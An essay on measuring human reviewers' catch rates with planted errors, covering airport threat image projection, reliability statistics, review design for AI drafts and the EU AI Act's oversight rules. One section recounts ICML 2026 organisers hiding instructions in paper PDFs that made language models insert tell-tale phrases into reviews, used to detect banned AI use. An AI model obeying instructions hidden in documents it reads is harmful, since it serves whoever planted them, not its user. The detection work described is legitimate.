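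Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection is software that adds pictures of weapons and explosives to some of the images. The idea is older than airport security. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors, according to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*. Before introducing the software at airports, American officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

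The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its January 2020 version, sets out how the software must behave. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how one European airport used it on cabin baggage. A test runs as follows:

1. The software merges a picture of a threat, such as a knife, with the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The position varies from bag to bag, and nothing on the screen may warn the screener.
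2. The screener either presses a button to report a prohibited item or lets the bag through.
3. A message tells the screener about a hit or a miss and shows the planted item. If the screener reported something when the software had planted nothing, a message explains that too.
4. After finding a planted item, the screener inspects the bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real threat. If there was no planted item, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
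5. The software logs the result under the screener's own login and keeps it for at least a year.

Airports typically plant items in 1% to 4% of bags and use the results partly for coaching. The TSA, the American agency that runs airport security, says on its page *Threat Image Projection* that it uses them to evaluate individual officers and shape training. At many European airports, screeners who score below a set level must take more training and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

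### Does planting improve detection?

Evidence that planting helps screeners find real threats is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the software, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways. American performance data are also secret, so outsiders can't check how large the gains were or whether they lasted.

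The same paper reports a laboratory test of planting, in which students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary searches raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. Planting seems to have worked mainly by making targets less rare, which counters the prevalence effect. It helped even when nobody told the students which planted targets they had missed.

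However, the planted targets raised the share of searches that contained a target from 20% to 40%. Screeners at an airport that plants items in 3% of bags still see mostly harmless luggage, so we can't tell from the laboratory result how much they gain. Planting only one of the two target letters also didn't help students find the other.

### Do the scores measure real ability?

Even if planting doesn't improve detection, it could still show who needs help. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at an airport saw over four years. In covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items on average. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in these tests. One who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images would find about 85% of the real items.

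The planted images were easier than the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of planted items probably finds a smaller share of real ones. Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose belongings in a tray, and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes may get high scores without getting better at finding weapons.

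Easy images also make it hard to tell good screeners from weak ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each screener's scores on odd and even days. Cabin-baggage screeners found nearly all the planted items, and after seven months the correlation between their two scores was only 0.33. Screeners of checked luggage saw harder images, and their correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

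At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years while the number of planted images needed for a minimally reliable comparison of screeners doubled, from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images. In Britain, an approved image library needs 10% new images each time its approval comes up for renewal, according to the CAA's *Threat image projection*.

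### Known answers and planted bugs

Companies that pay people to label images or text for training AI often mix in items that an expert has already labelled. They compare each worker's answers with the expert's, and may retrain or drop workers who get too many wrong. These known-answer items can include sound cases as well as faulty ones, so they measure false alarms too. A firm could test its reviewers the same way, using old AI drafts whose faults it knows. But people recognise items they have seen before, and a mistake in the answer key will penalise workers who answer correctly.

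Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to see how many the testers find, a method called error seeding. Mutation testing automates a similar idea. A tool makes hundreds of small changes to a program, for example replacing "greater than" with "at least", and runs the program's tests on each altered copy. The share of changes that make a test fail indicates how thorough the tests are. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them. Similarly, a planted "error" in a document may turn out to be an acceptable alternative wording, in which case a reviewer who leaves it alone hasn't missed an error.

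### How many planted errors are enough?

A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but luck affects the result, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The table shows how this range narrows as the number of planted errors grows. The last column assumes that the reviewer checks 20 drafts a day and that 3% of them contain a planted error.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Working days needed |
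|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 55% to 82% | 67 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 167 |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% | 533 |

Forty planted errors each are too few to rank reviewers. If ten reviewers all had a true catch rate of 70%, the luckiest would typically score about 81% and the unluckiest about 59%. A manager who gave one a bonus and the other a warning would be acting on chance. It takes about 290 planted errors each to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. Larger differences take fewer, and about 50 each would usually be enough to distinguish 85% from 60%.

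A firm can learn about its whole team much sooner. If eight reviewers each check 40 drafts with planted errors, the firm has 320 results in about three months. That is enough to show whether a training course or a new tool has changed the team's catch rate by about ten percentage points, provided the planted errors were equally hard to catch before and after.

Psychologists use a measure called reliability to decide whether scores are good enough for comparing people. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has

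reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues confirmed that this formula fits airport data. If 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82 and 400 give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months. The reviewer with 20 drafts a day would see about 75 planted errors in that time, so a firm would have to wait much longer before acting on an individual's score.

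### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also help a firm estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose the reviewer who caught 28 of 40 planted errors also found 14 real errors in the same documents. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones,

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate = 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

so about six remain. Because the catch rate could be anywhere from 55% to 82%, the total could be anywhere from 17 to 26. Even that range is too narrow, because luck also affects how many real errors the reviewer finds.

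The estimate of remaining errors is far too low if the planted errors are too easy to catch. If the reviewer catches 70% of planted errors but only 35% of real ones, there were 40 real errors and 26 remain, though the firm believes only six do. False alarms make the estimate too high. If four of the 14 "real errors" were correct, the estimated total should be about 14, not 20.

A firm can avoid planting anything by having two people check the same document separately. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds ten, and six are the same. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%, so the ten errors are about half of the total:

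estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Luck matters with numbers this small. With five errors in common the estimated total would be 24, and with seven it would be 17.

This method requires the two reviewers' catches to be independent, and they rarely are, because some errors are easier for everybody to catch. Suppose the document really contains 20 errors, but the correlation between the two reviewers' catches is 0.4, which is within the range Zubeldia and colleagues measured for pairs of AI checkers. The reviewers would then have about eight errors in common. They would have found 14 different errors and estimated a total of 15, so they would think one remained when there were six. Adding ten errors that neither reviewer can recognise would not change the estimate.

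The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on citations, they may find only two of the same errors, and the formula then gives a total of 60. A firm should therefore give both reviewers the same instructions, keep them from discussing the document, and decide beforehand when two comments refer to the same error.

### Blind re-review

A firm can also have a second reviewer reread a random sample of the drafts that the first reviewer passed, mixed with some flagged drafts so that the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. This method uses errors that occur in ordinary work, at their ordinary frequency, so nobody has to invent realistic ones.

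Its weakness is that escaped errors may be rare. In the worked example with 1,000 drafts, the reviewer caught 35 faulty drafts and passed 870. Suppose a colleague rereads 200 of those 870 and finds three faulty ones. That suggests about 13 of the 870 are faulty, for a catch rate of 35 ÷ 48, or 73%. But because the estimate rests on only three drafts, the true number of faulty drafts among the 870 could plausibly be anywhere from four to 35, and the catch rate anywhere from 50% to 90%. The firm would learn less from rereading 200 drafts than from planting 40 errors.

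The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer catches every error. If the second reviewer catches only 70%, the best estimate is 19 escaped drafts and a catch rate of 65%. The two reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error, as the two students who checked the equity-research outputs did, so an expert has to settle the differences. Blind re-review is still useful for checking whether planted errors are too easy. They are if reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but re-review suggests they catch about half of the real ones.

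### Making planted errors realistic

The best source of planted errors is probably the firm's own record of errors that escaped review, since these have already fooled somebody. A firm without such a record can ask a language model for a convincing but wrong version of a paragraph. An expert then has to confirm that it is wrong and that a good reviewer could tell from the available material. Litvak's first set of errors for AI checkers proved too easy, so a firm should try its planted errors on a few people before using them to judge anyone, and replace those that nearly everyone finds.

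The right frequency depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If 5% of drafts are faulty, adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 drafts raises the share to only about 7%. If 0.5% are faulty, it raises the share fivefold, to 2.5%, which gives reviewers much more reason to stay alert. But in Lijo's model, when errors are rare and minor enough, the best policy is not to check at all, and planted errors would waste time by making people check drafts that don't need it.

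### Counting false alarms

A firm that tracks only catch rates will reward reviewers for flagging too much. Suppose one reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted errors and flags 10% of sound drafts, while another catches 34 and flags 30%. The second has the better catch rate, 85% versus 70%, but is slightly worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 versus 1.8.

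Differences like this occur in practice. Individual cabin-baggage screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study reported threats in 0% to 19% of bags without a planted item. Some of those reports may have been correct, because passengers do carry prohibited items. The software for checked luggage avoids this problem by showing complete X-ray images of harmless bags, so any report on one of them must be a false alarm. A firm can do the same with drafts that an expert has confirmed are sound.

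Feedback on false alarms needs careful wording. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it planted nothing. A reviewer who flags a suspicious figure could make the same mistake, so the feedback should say that the firm didn't plant an error there and that the reviewer still needs to check the figure.

### Removing planted errors before release

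Reviewers who catch 70% of planted errors leave 30% in the drafts, so the firm can't rely on them to remove every one. The software should keep a clean copy of each draft and restore it as soon as the reviewer approves or rejects the altered version. The reviewer then checks the clean copy, just as a baggage screener inspects the bag again. If a reviewer's approval sends the draft straight to a customer or patient, the firm should test reviewers on copies outside the live system. The firm should also exclude planted errors from the AI's measured error rate and from any data it uses to train a model.

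### Coaching or punishment

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. This gives them a reason to take the test seriously, but also to learn what planted items look like, warn colleagues, or flag anything doubtful. Individual scores are often too unreliable to justify a penalty. In the last six months of Buser and colleagues' data, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 planted images per screener, more than any screener saw.

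Coaching can rely on weaker evidence, because a mistaken decision leads only to some unnecessary practice. If a reviewer misses six of eight planted omissions, a manager can suggest working from the source to the draft without concluding that the reviewer is bad at the job. In October 2026, a partner at the consultancy KPMG India, writing in Business Today, recommended tracking how often reviewers intervene and how consistently they treat similar cases, and using the results to support reviewers rather than punish them.

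### Testing whether anyone did the review

A firm may also want to know whether its reviewers are doing the checking themselves. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they and the other organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught reviewers who had used AI to write reviews after agreeing not to. Some reviewers worked under a ban on language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to accept the ban.

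In the PDF of every paper, the organisers hid an instruction that human readers wouldn't see, asking language models to include two particular phrases in their review. Software picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit both phrases.

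The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had accepted the ban, and a person checked every one. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method had wrongly flagged any of them. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had to review in order to submit papers.

The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but the true rate of violations was higher, partly because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 990 reviews produced by the same kind of copying. Reviewers could also avoid detection by rewording the text or removing the instruction. The method was public for almost the whole review period, which makes the number caught more striking.

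This test can't measure a catch rate, because someone who read a paper closely and then had a chatbot write up their criticisms would fail, while someone who skimmed it without AI would pass. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews. In an office, an obvious planted error may be a better test of whether anyone read the draft. A reviewer who misses a wrong date may lack skill or attention, but one who approves a report with a paragraph about the wrong company probably hasn't read it.

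Hidden tests can also damage trust. Some reviewers objected when another AI conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said the organisers were treating reviewers "as suspects". He saw the hidden text after converting a paper to another format, and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. But Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

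Auer's mistake shows that a planted item can harm someone who isn't being tested. A reviewer who finds a planted error in a colleague's report might likewise blame the colleague. Telling everyone beforehand that the firm plants errors, but not where, would reduce this risk and make the test seem less like a trap. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the software was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests.

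### Who does this with AI output?

There is little public evidence that organisations plant errors in AI output to monitor their own reviewers. Most of what appeared in 2025 and 2026 is advice. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations whose staff review automated decisions. The KPMG partner recommends letting reviewers practise safely on collections of cases with planted errors. Neither suggestion shows that firms have done this or that it worked.

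The ICML case is documented practice, but it tested compliance with a rule on using AI. Biro and colleagues measured how many errors physicians caught in AI drafts, but in a simulation with fictitious patients rather than in a hospital's routine monitoring. The best evidence on the use of planted items in daily work still comes from airports, where the items are guns and knives rather than plausible sentences.

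Some firms may plant errors and track catch rates without saying so. Publishing a low catch rate could alarm customers, and describing the planted errors could help reviewers recognise them. The NeurIPS organisers gave a similar reason for refusing to discuss their hidden instructions in detail. But this secrecy makes it hard for a firm to know whether a catch rate of 70% is good, and for reviewers to prove to a new employer that they are unusually good at catching errors.

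## Limiting and structuring the checking task

If reviewers miss too many planted errors, a firm can retrain them or change the task. A reviewer who overlooks a wrong figure in the fortieth draft of the afternoon might have caught it in the fifth, or if told to check only figures. Experiments support some changes to the task, while others rest on custom or on reasoning from related work.

### Limits on quantity

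The European Commission's 2015 regulation on airport security limits how long screeners can view X-ray images continuously. People who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The same limits apply to checked luggage and cargo. Under this schedule, a screener views images for 40 minutes in each hour, so an airport needs three screeners where it would otherwise need two. But screeners don't have to rest during the ten minutes and can spend them searching bags.

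The evidence for the 20-minute limit is weak. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes a simulation in which screeners examined cabin baggage for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group got worse over the hour, and breaks reduced distress but didn't improve detection. An hour in a simulator can't show what happens late in a long shift, and the vigilance decrement may take longer to appear in real work. Still, a firm that copied the rule for document review would have more reason to expect happier reviewers than fewer missed errors.

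Software teams often limit the amount of code in each review instead. Researchers have compared the size and pace of reviews with the number of defects reviewers find, but the results are hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so the number found per line isn't a catch rate. A large change may consist mostly of renamed variables and have few defects to find. Reviewers also slow down when code looks bad, so slow reviews would turn up more defects even if pace had no effect. Researchers could test this more fairly by planting bugs and assigning reviewers a pace at random.

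Lijo's assumption of a steady search gives a rough idea of what to expect:

catch rate when rushed = 1 − (1 − usual catch rate)^(share of usual time)

A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in 12 minutes would catch 45% in six minutes. If the number of drafts increased fivefold, the reviewer would have 2.4 minutes for each and would catch 21%. The real loss could be greater, because opening the sources takes the same time however rushed the reviewer is.

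### One question at a time

Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' test missed a misspelled medicine name in a reply to a patient. They had to judge the advice, the tone and the facts at once. A reviewer can instead read a draft several times, checking one thing each time, such as whether every figure matches its source.

The main advantage is that the reviewer doesn't have to suspect an error before looking for it. A pharmacist who compares every tablet strength with its label will check the 160 mg entry whether or not it looks odd. This should also help with rare errors, although someone who has compared 500 correct strengths may stop reading the labels carefully.

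Checklists also narrow the task. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) classes them as cognitive forcing functions, measures that interrupt quick judgements and make people think a decision through. It cites studies of medical diagnosis in which such measures improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias did. Those clinicians were making their own diagnoses, so the studies are only indirect evidence about checking AI output.

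Reviewers can tick a box without looking, as Bainbridge's warning about logged readings suggests. A blank field where they must enter the dose from the label is harder to complete without looking, and the software can compare the entry with the draft.

Extra passes have to earn their time. Suppose they add six minutes to each check, 5% of drafts are faulty, and catching an error saves 590 minutes of later work, as in Lijo's example. The passes are worthwhile if they raise the catch rate by more than

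6 ÷ (0.05 × 590) = 20 percentage points

If only 1% of drafts are faulty, even catching every error wouldn't justify the time. A list can also increase false alarms, as it did for GPT-5.5 in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, and people might respond similarly. No list covers every way a draft can fail, so one pass should remain an ordinary reading with no fixed question.

### Matching the check to the reviewer

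Narrow checks also suit new reviewers, who can do some of them well before they know the subject. A firm could start people on old drafts with known answers and widen their work in stages:

1. Compare names, dates and figures with the source.
2. Open each cited page and decide whether it supports the claim.
3. Work from the source to the draft and look for omissions.
4. Judge the reasoning, and whether the draft answers the original request.

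A reviewer would move to the next stage after, for example, catching 80% of planted errors with a false alarm rate below 10%, on a test with enough planted errors to rule out luck. Each stage needs its own test, because someone excellent at comparing figures may be no better than a beginner at spotting a faulty inference. Until the reviewer qualifies for all four stages, somebody else has to do the remaining checks.

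Google reportedly did the opposite in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a TechCrunch report about contract workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Under earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not supposed to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful and required special consent. One contractor replied that they had thought skipping was meant to pass the prompt to "someone better".

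Google told Engadget that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A rater who knows no medicine can tell whether an answer is readable. But if five raters praise the layout of a medical answer and none can judge the dose, a high combined score doesn't show that the dose is safe. A form that records layout and accuracy separately would avoid this, provided that answers with a blank accuracy field go to someone qualified. The raters were also giving feedback on a model rather than approving answers for use. In an office, where approval releases the draft, a reviewer who has to approve work in an unfamiliar field may let through errors that they would have stopped by refusing.

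### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

An AI's draft can sway even a qualified reviewer. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether delaying the AI's suggestion would help. They showed photographs of meals to people recruited online and analysed 199 participants' answers. For each meal, participants chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the questions.

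Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in some cases, its stated confidence. A third group used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Design | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
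|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than participants without AI. The three designs didn't differ reliably. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept a suggestion, but it doesn't show that having them answer first works better than the other two designs.

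Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost on the AI's right suggestions most of what they gained on its wrong ones. Based on the averages in the table, people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestions immediately. If any departure from the AI's choice counts as a flag, sensitivity (d′) was roughly 0.5 with the forcing designs and 0.2 without them. This means people got somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, in addition to disagreeing with the AI more often.

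Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm that lets staff choose the tool they like best may miss more errors. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work raised their share of completely right answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants were all members of the public choosing ingredients, so professionals may respond differently.

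Answering first is practical when the answer is short, as with a diagnosis or a valuation, but for a 20-page report it would mean doing the whole job again. A quicker version is for the reviewer to read the request and the source, write down the two or three conclusions and figures the report should contain, and only then open the draft. This would probably help most with catching omissions, because the draft couldn't influence the reviewer's list.

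### Access to the sources

A reviewer who disagrees with the machine needs evidence to settle the matter. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) combined an answer-first design with access to sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system, CORA, with passages it had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

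The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). All the physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer, so the results don't show how often they would have been right in those cases if they had seen it first.

The sources made CORA's answer more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians resisted CORA's answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported it, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did. Those numbers are small, and the supporting passages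 weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support in them.

This may be because the physicians saw only the passages CORA retrieved. A passage can be accurate and still leave out the exception that makes the answer wrong. Direct access should therefore include the whole document and a way to search it, so that the reviewer can look for evidence both for and against the draft.

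Even so, the absence of support is a useful warning. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was wrong on 7% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting passage and on 34% of the rest. A reviewer with too many drafts could reasonably start with those whose citations don't support what they say.

### Confidence signals

Software can provide such warnings automatically. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of these automatic warnings with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, the same proportion as in the group's earlier trial.

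One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and coloured light for each recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that and 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

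The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with bad advice, it was about 15 points in those cases. That would be a substantial benefit from a simple addition to the screen. But the accuracy figure and the light always appeared together, so it is unclear from this trial which of them helped.

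The published summary gives no separate result for cases where the light was misleading. A faulty recommendation is unlikely to get a green light, because green requires complete confidence from all three models. Orange may be the bigger problem, because it covers both faulty recommendations that the models rated as plausible and sound ones that they rated as slightly doubtful. The lights may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in practice, because the trial used inserted errors. GPT-5.1 wrote the rest of the text and supplies one of the three ratings, and it may be less likely to catch its own errors than inserted ones.

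Other experiments suggest that misleading signals make reviewers worse at catching errors. Chen's mammogram readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked than they had without it, and the dermatologists were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation appeared to support it. Liu and colleagues report that explanations of an AI's decision sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

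Whether a signal helps overall depends on how many faulty drafts it marks. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors without a signal, 90% under a red light and 30% under a green one. The signal raises the overall catch rate only if it turns red for more than

(70 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 67%

of faulty drafts. If it marks 80%, the reviewer catches 78% of errors. If it marks half, the reviewer catches 60% and would do better without it. These catch rates are invented, but a firm can measure its own by planting errors under lights of each colour.

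### A second independent reader

A second reviewer can catch errors the first misses if the two work separately. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, and about 83% if their misses had a correlation of 0.4. Together they would also wrongly flag 15% to 19% of sound drafts, compared with 10% for one reviewer.

In Lijo's model, one reviewer who searches for twice as long also catches 91%, so a second reader is no better than extra time when the first was merely rushed. A second reader is more useful when the first lacks some knowledge or has already decided to trust the draft, since more time won't help with either. This benefit depends on the second reader forming a separate opinion. Someone who sees a colleague's signature may assume the hard work is done, so the software should hide the first verdict until the second reader has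 submitted theirs.

Reviewers also find fewer errors by reading a draft a second time than by reading one nobody has checked. If 5% of drafts are faulty, reviewers catch 3.5 errors in 100 first readings and about 0.6 to 1 more in 100 second readings. Reading a draft twice is the better use of time only if its errors do roughly three to six times as much harm as those in an unread draft. Even in breast screening, where the stakes are high and double reading is traditional, a second person isn't always the best addition. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did less reading.

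### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match from certain biometric identification systems unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

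For high-risk systems in general, the article requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk. The system's provider must build them in, specify them for the organisation that uses the system, or do both.

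These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. Much ordinary office drafting falls outside both groups.

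Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum workload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the overseer has 12 minutes per case or two. The duty to enable awareness of the bias also looks weak, because people in the training studies still accepted many wrong answers after being warned and trained. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight. Planted errors are one possible test, since they measure whether overseers catch mistakes rather than whether they know they might miss them.

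### A plan for 500 drafts a day

Consider a research company whose AI system produces 500 drafts a day and whose reviewers can check 100 of them properly. Each check takes 12 minutes, or 20 hours in all, which four reviewers can share at five hours each. They catch 70% of errors, and 5% of drafts are faulty. The company could divide the work as follows:

| Type of draft | Number | What the company does | Full checks |
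|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that clients ordered | 60 | Checks every one | 60 |
| Client notes that nobody ordered | 100 | Checks the 20 most useful and refuses the other 80 | 20 |
| Internal summaries of articles | 340 | Checks 20 at random and releases the rest, labelled as unchecked | 20 |

About 1.2 faulty drafts a day would reach clients, compared with about 6.9 if the reviewers picked 100 of the 500 at random and the company released everything. Most of the improvement comes from refusing drafts, because the 80 refused notes contain four faulty ones, while checking the other 80 client documents catches 2.8.

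The company could instead spread the same 20 hours over all 160 client documents, at 7.5 minutes each. Under a steady search, 3.8 faulty documents would reach clients. That is fewer than the 5.2 that would get through if the company checked 80 documents and released the other 80 unread, because the first minutes of a search find the most errors. But 3.8 is still three times as many as under the plan, and the calculation ignores the time needed to open and read each document.

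Refusing the 80 notes also means losing the 76 that were sound. If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, an unchecked note wastes an average of 30 minutes (5% of 600). A note worth less than that to clients shouldn't go out unchecked. Notes that nobody ordered may often be worth less, and the company could stop generating them. It should also refuse any draft whose sources the reviewers can't open, or whose subject none of them knows. If a client ordered such a report, the company needs to bring in an outside expert or tell the client that the report will be late.

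The internal summaries are different because a colleague can open the original article, and mistakes are usually easy to fix. The daily sample of 20 catches fewer than one of the 17 faulty summaries, so it offers almost no protection, but it can show whether the error rate has changed. On about half of days it will contain no errors, even at an error rate of 5%. After 20 working days the reviewers will have checked 400 summaries and found about 14 errors, which would put the true rate between 3% and 8%. If most of those errors are in one type of summary, the company can start checking every summary of that type, and refuse more of the unordered notes to free the time.

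The ordered reports justify the more time-consuming methods. A reviewer would write down the conclusions they expect from the sources before opening the draft, then make separate passes for figures, citations and omissions. If these steps take more than 12 minutes per report, the daily limit of 100 has to come down. If clients order 130 reports in one day, 30 should wait until the next morning, because the limit protects no one if it rises whenever the queue grows.

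## What pay, hiring and workloads show

A company that turns away work because its reviewers have no time has a shortage of checking. If AI is making such shortages common, as Catalini and colleagues' model predicts, people should be spending a larger share of their hours on checking. Firms should also be producing more work than they release because they can't review it all. And employers should be paying more for checking than for other work that takes the same expertise.

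### Hours spent checking

There are many surveys about fixing AI output, but few researchers have timed anyone doing it. According to one widely repeated figure, 57% of managers have had to fix or redo a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI. The figure comes from Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), an online survey of 2,078 employed Americans. Founder Reports, a website that publishes interviews with company founders, names no outside sponsor, so it presumably paid for the survey itself. It asks anyone who cites the results to link to its site, which gives it a reason to prefer striking figures.

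The 57% covers managers and senior leaders. The figure was 38% among staff who manage nobody and 63% among vice-presidents and top executives. But managers corrected their staff's work long before AI, and the published results give no comparable figure for work done without it. Someone who rewrote a memo once also counts the same as someone who rewrites one every day. Even at companies that require AI, only 17% of workers said they regularly fixed colleagues' AI output.

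The people in the Founder Reports (2026) survey used AI more than most workers. Thirty-eight per cent used it daily, whereas *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports 13% in a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees two months earlier. Fifty-nine per cent of the daily users had fixed a colleague's work, compared with 45% of all workers in the Founder Reports survey. If that survey had the same share of daily users as Gallup's, the 45% would fall to about 39%. It would probably fall further, because Gallup also found many more people who rarely or never use AI at work.

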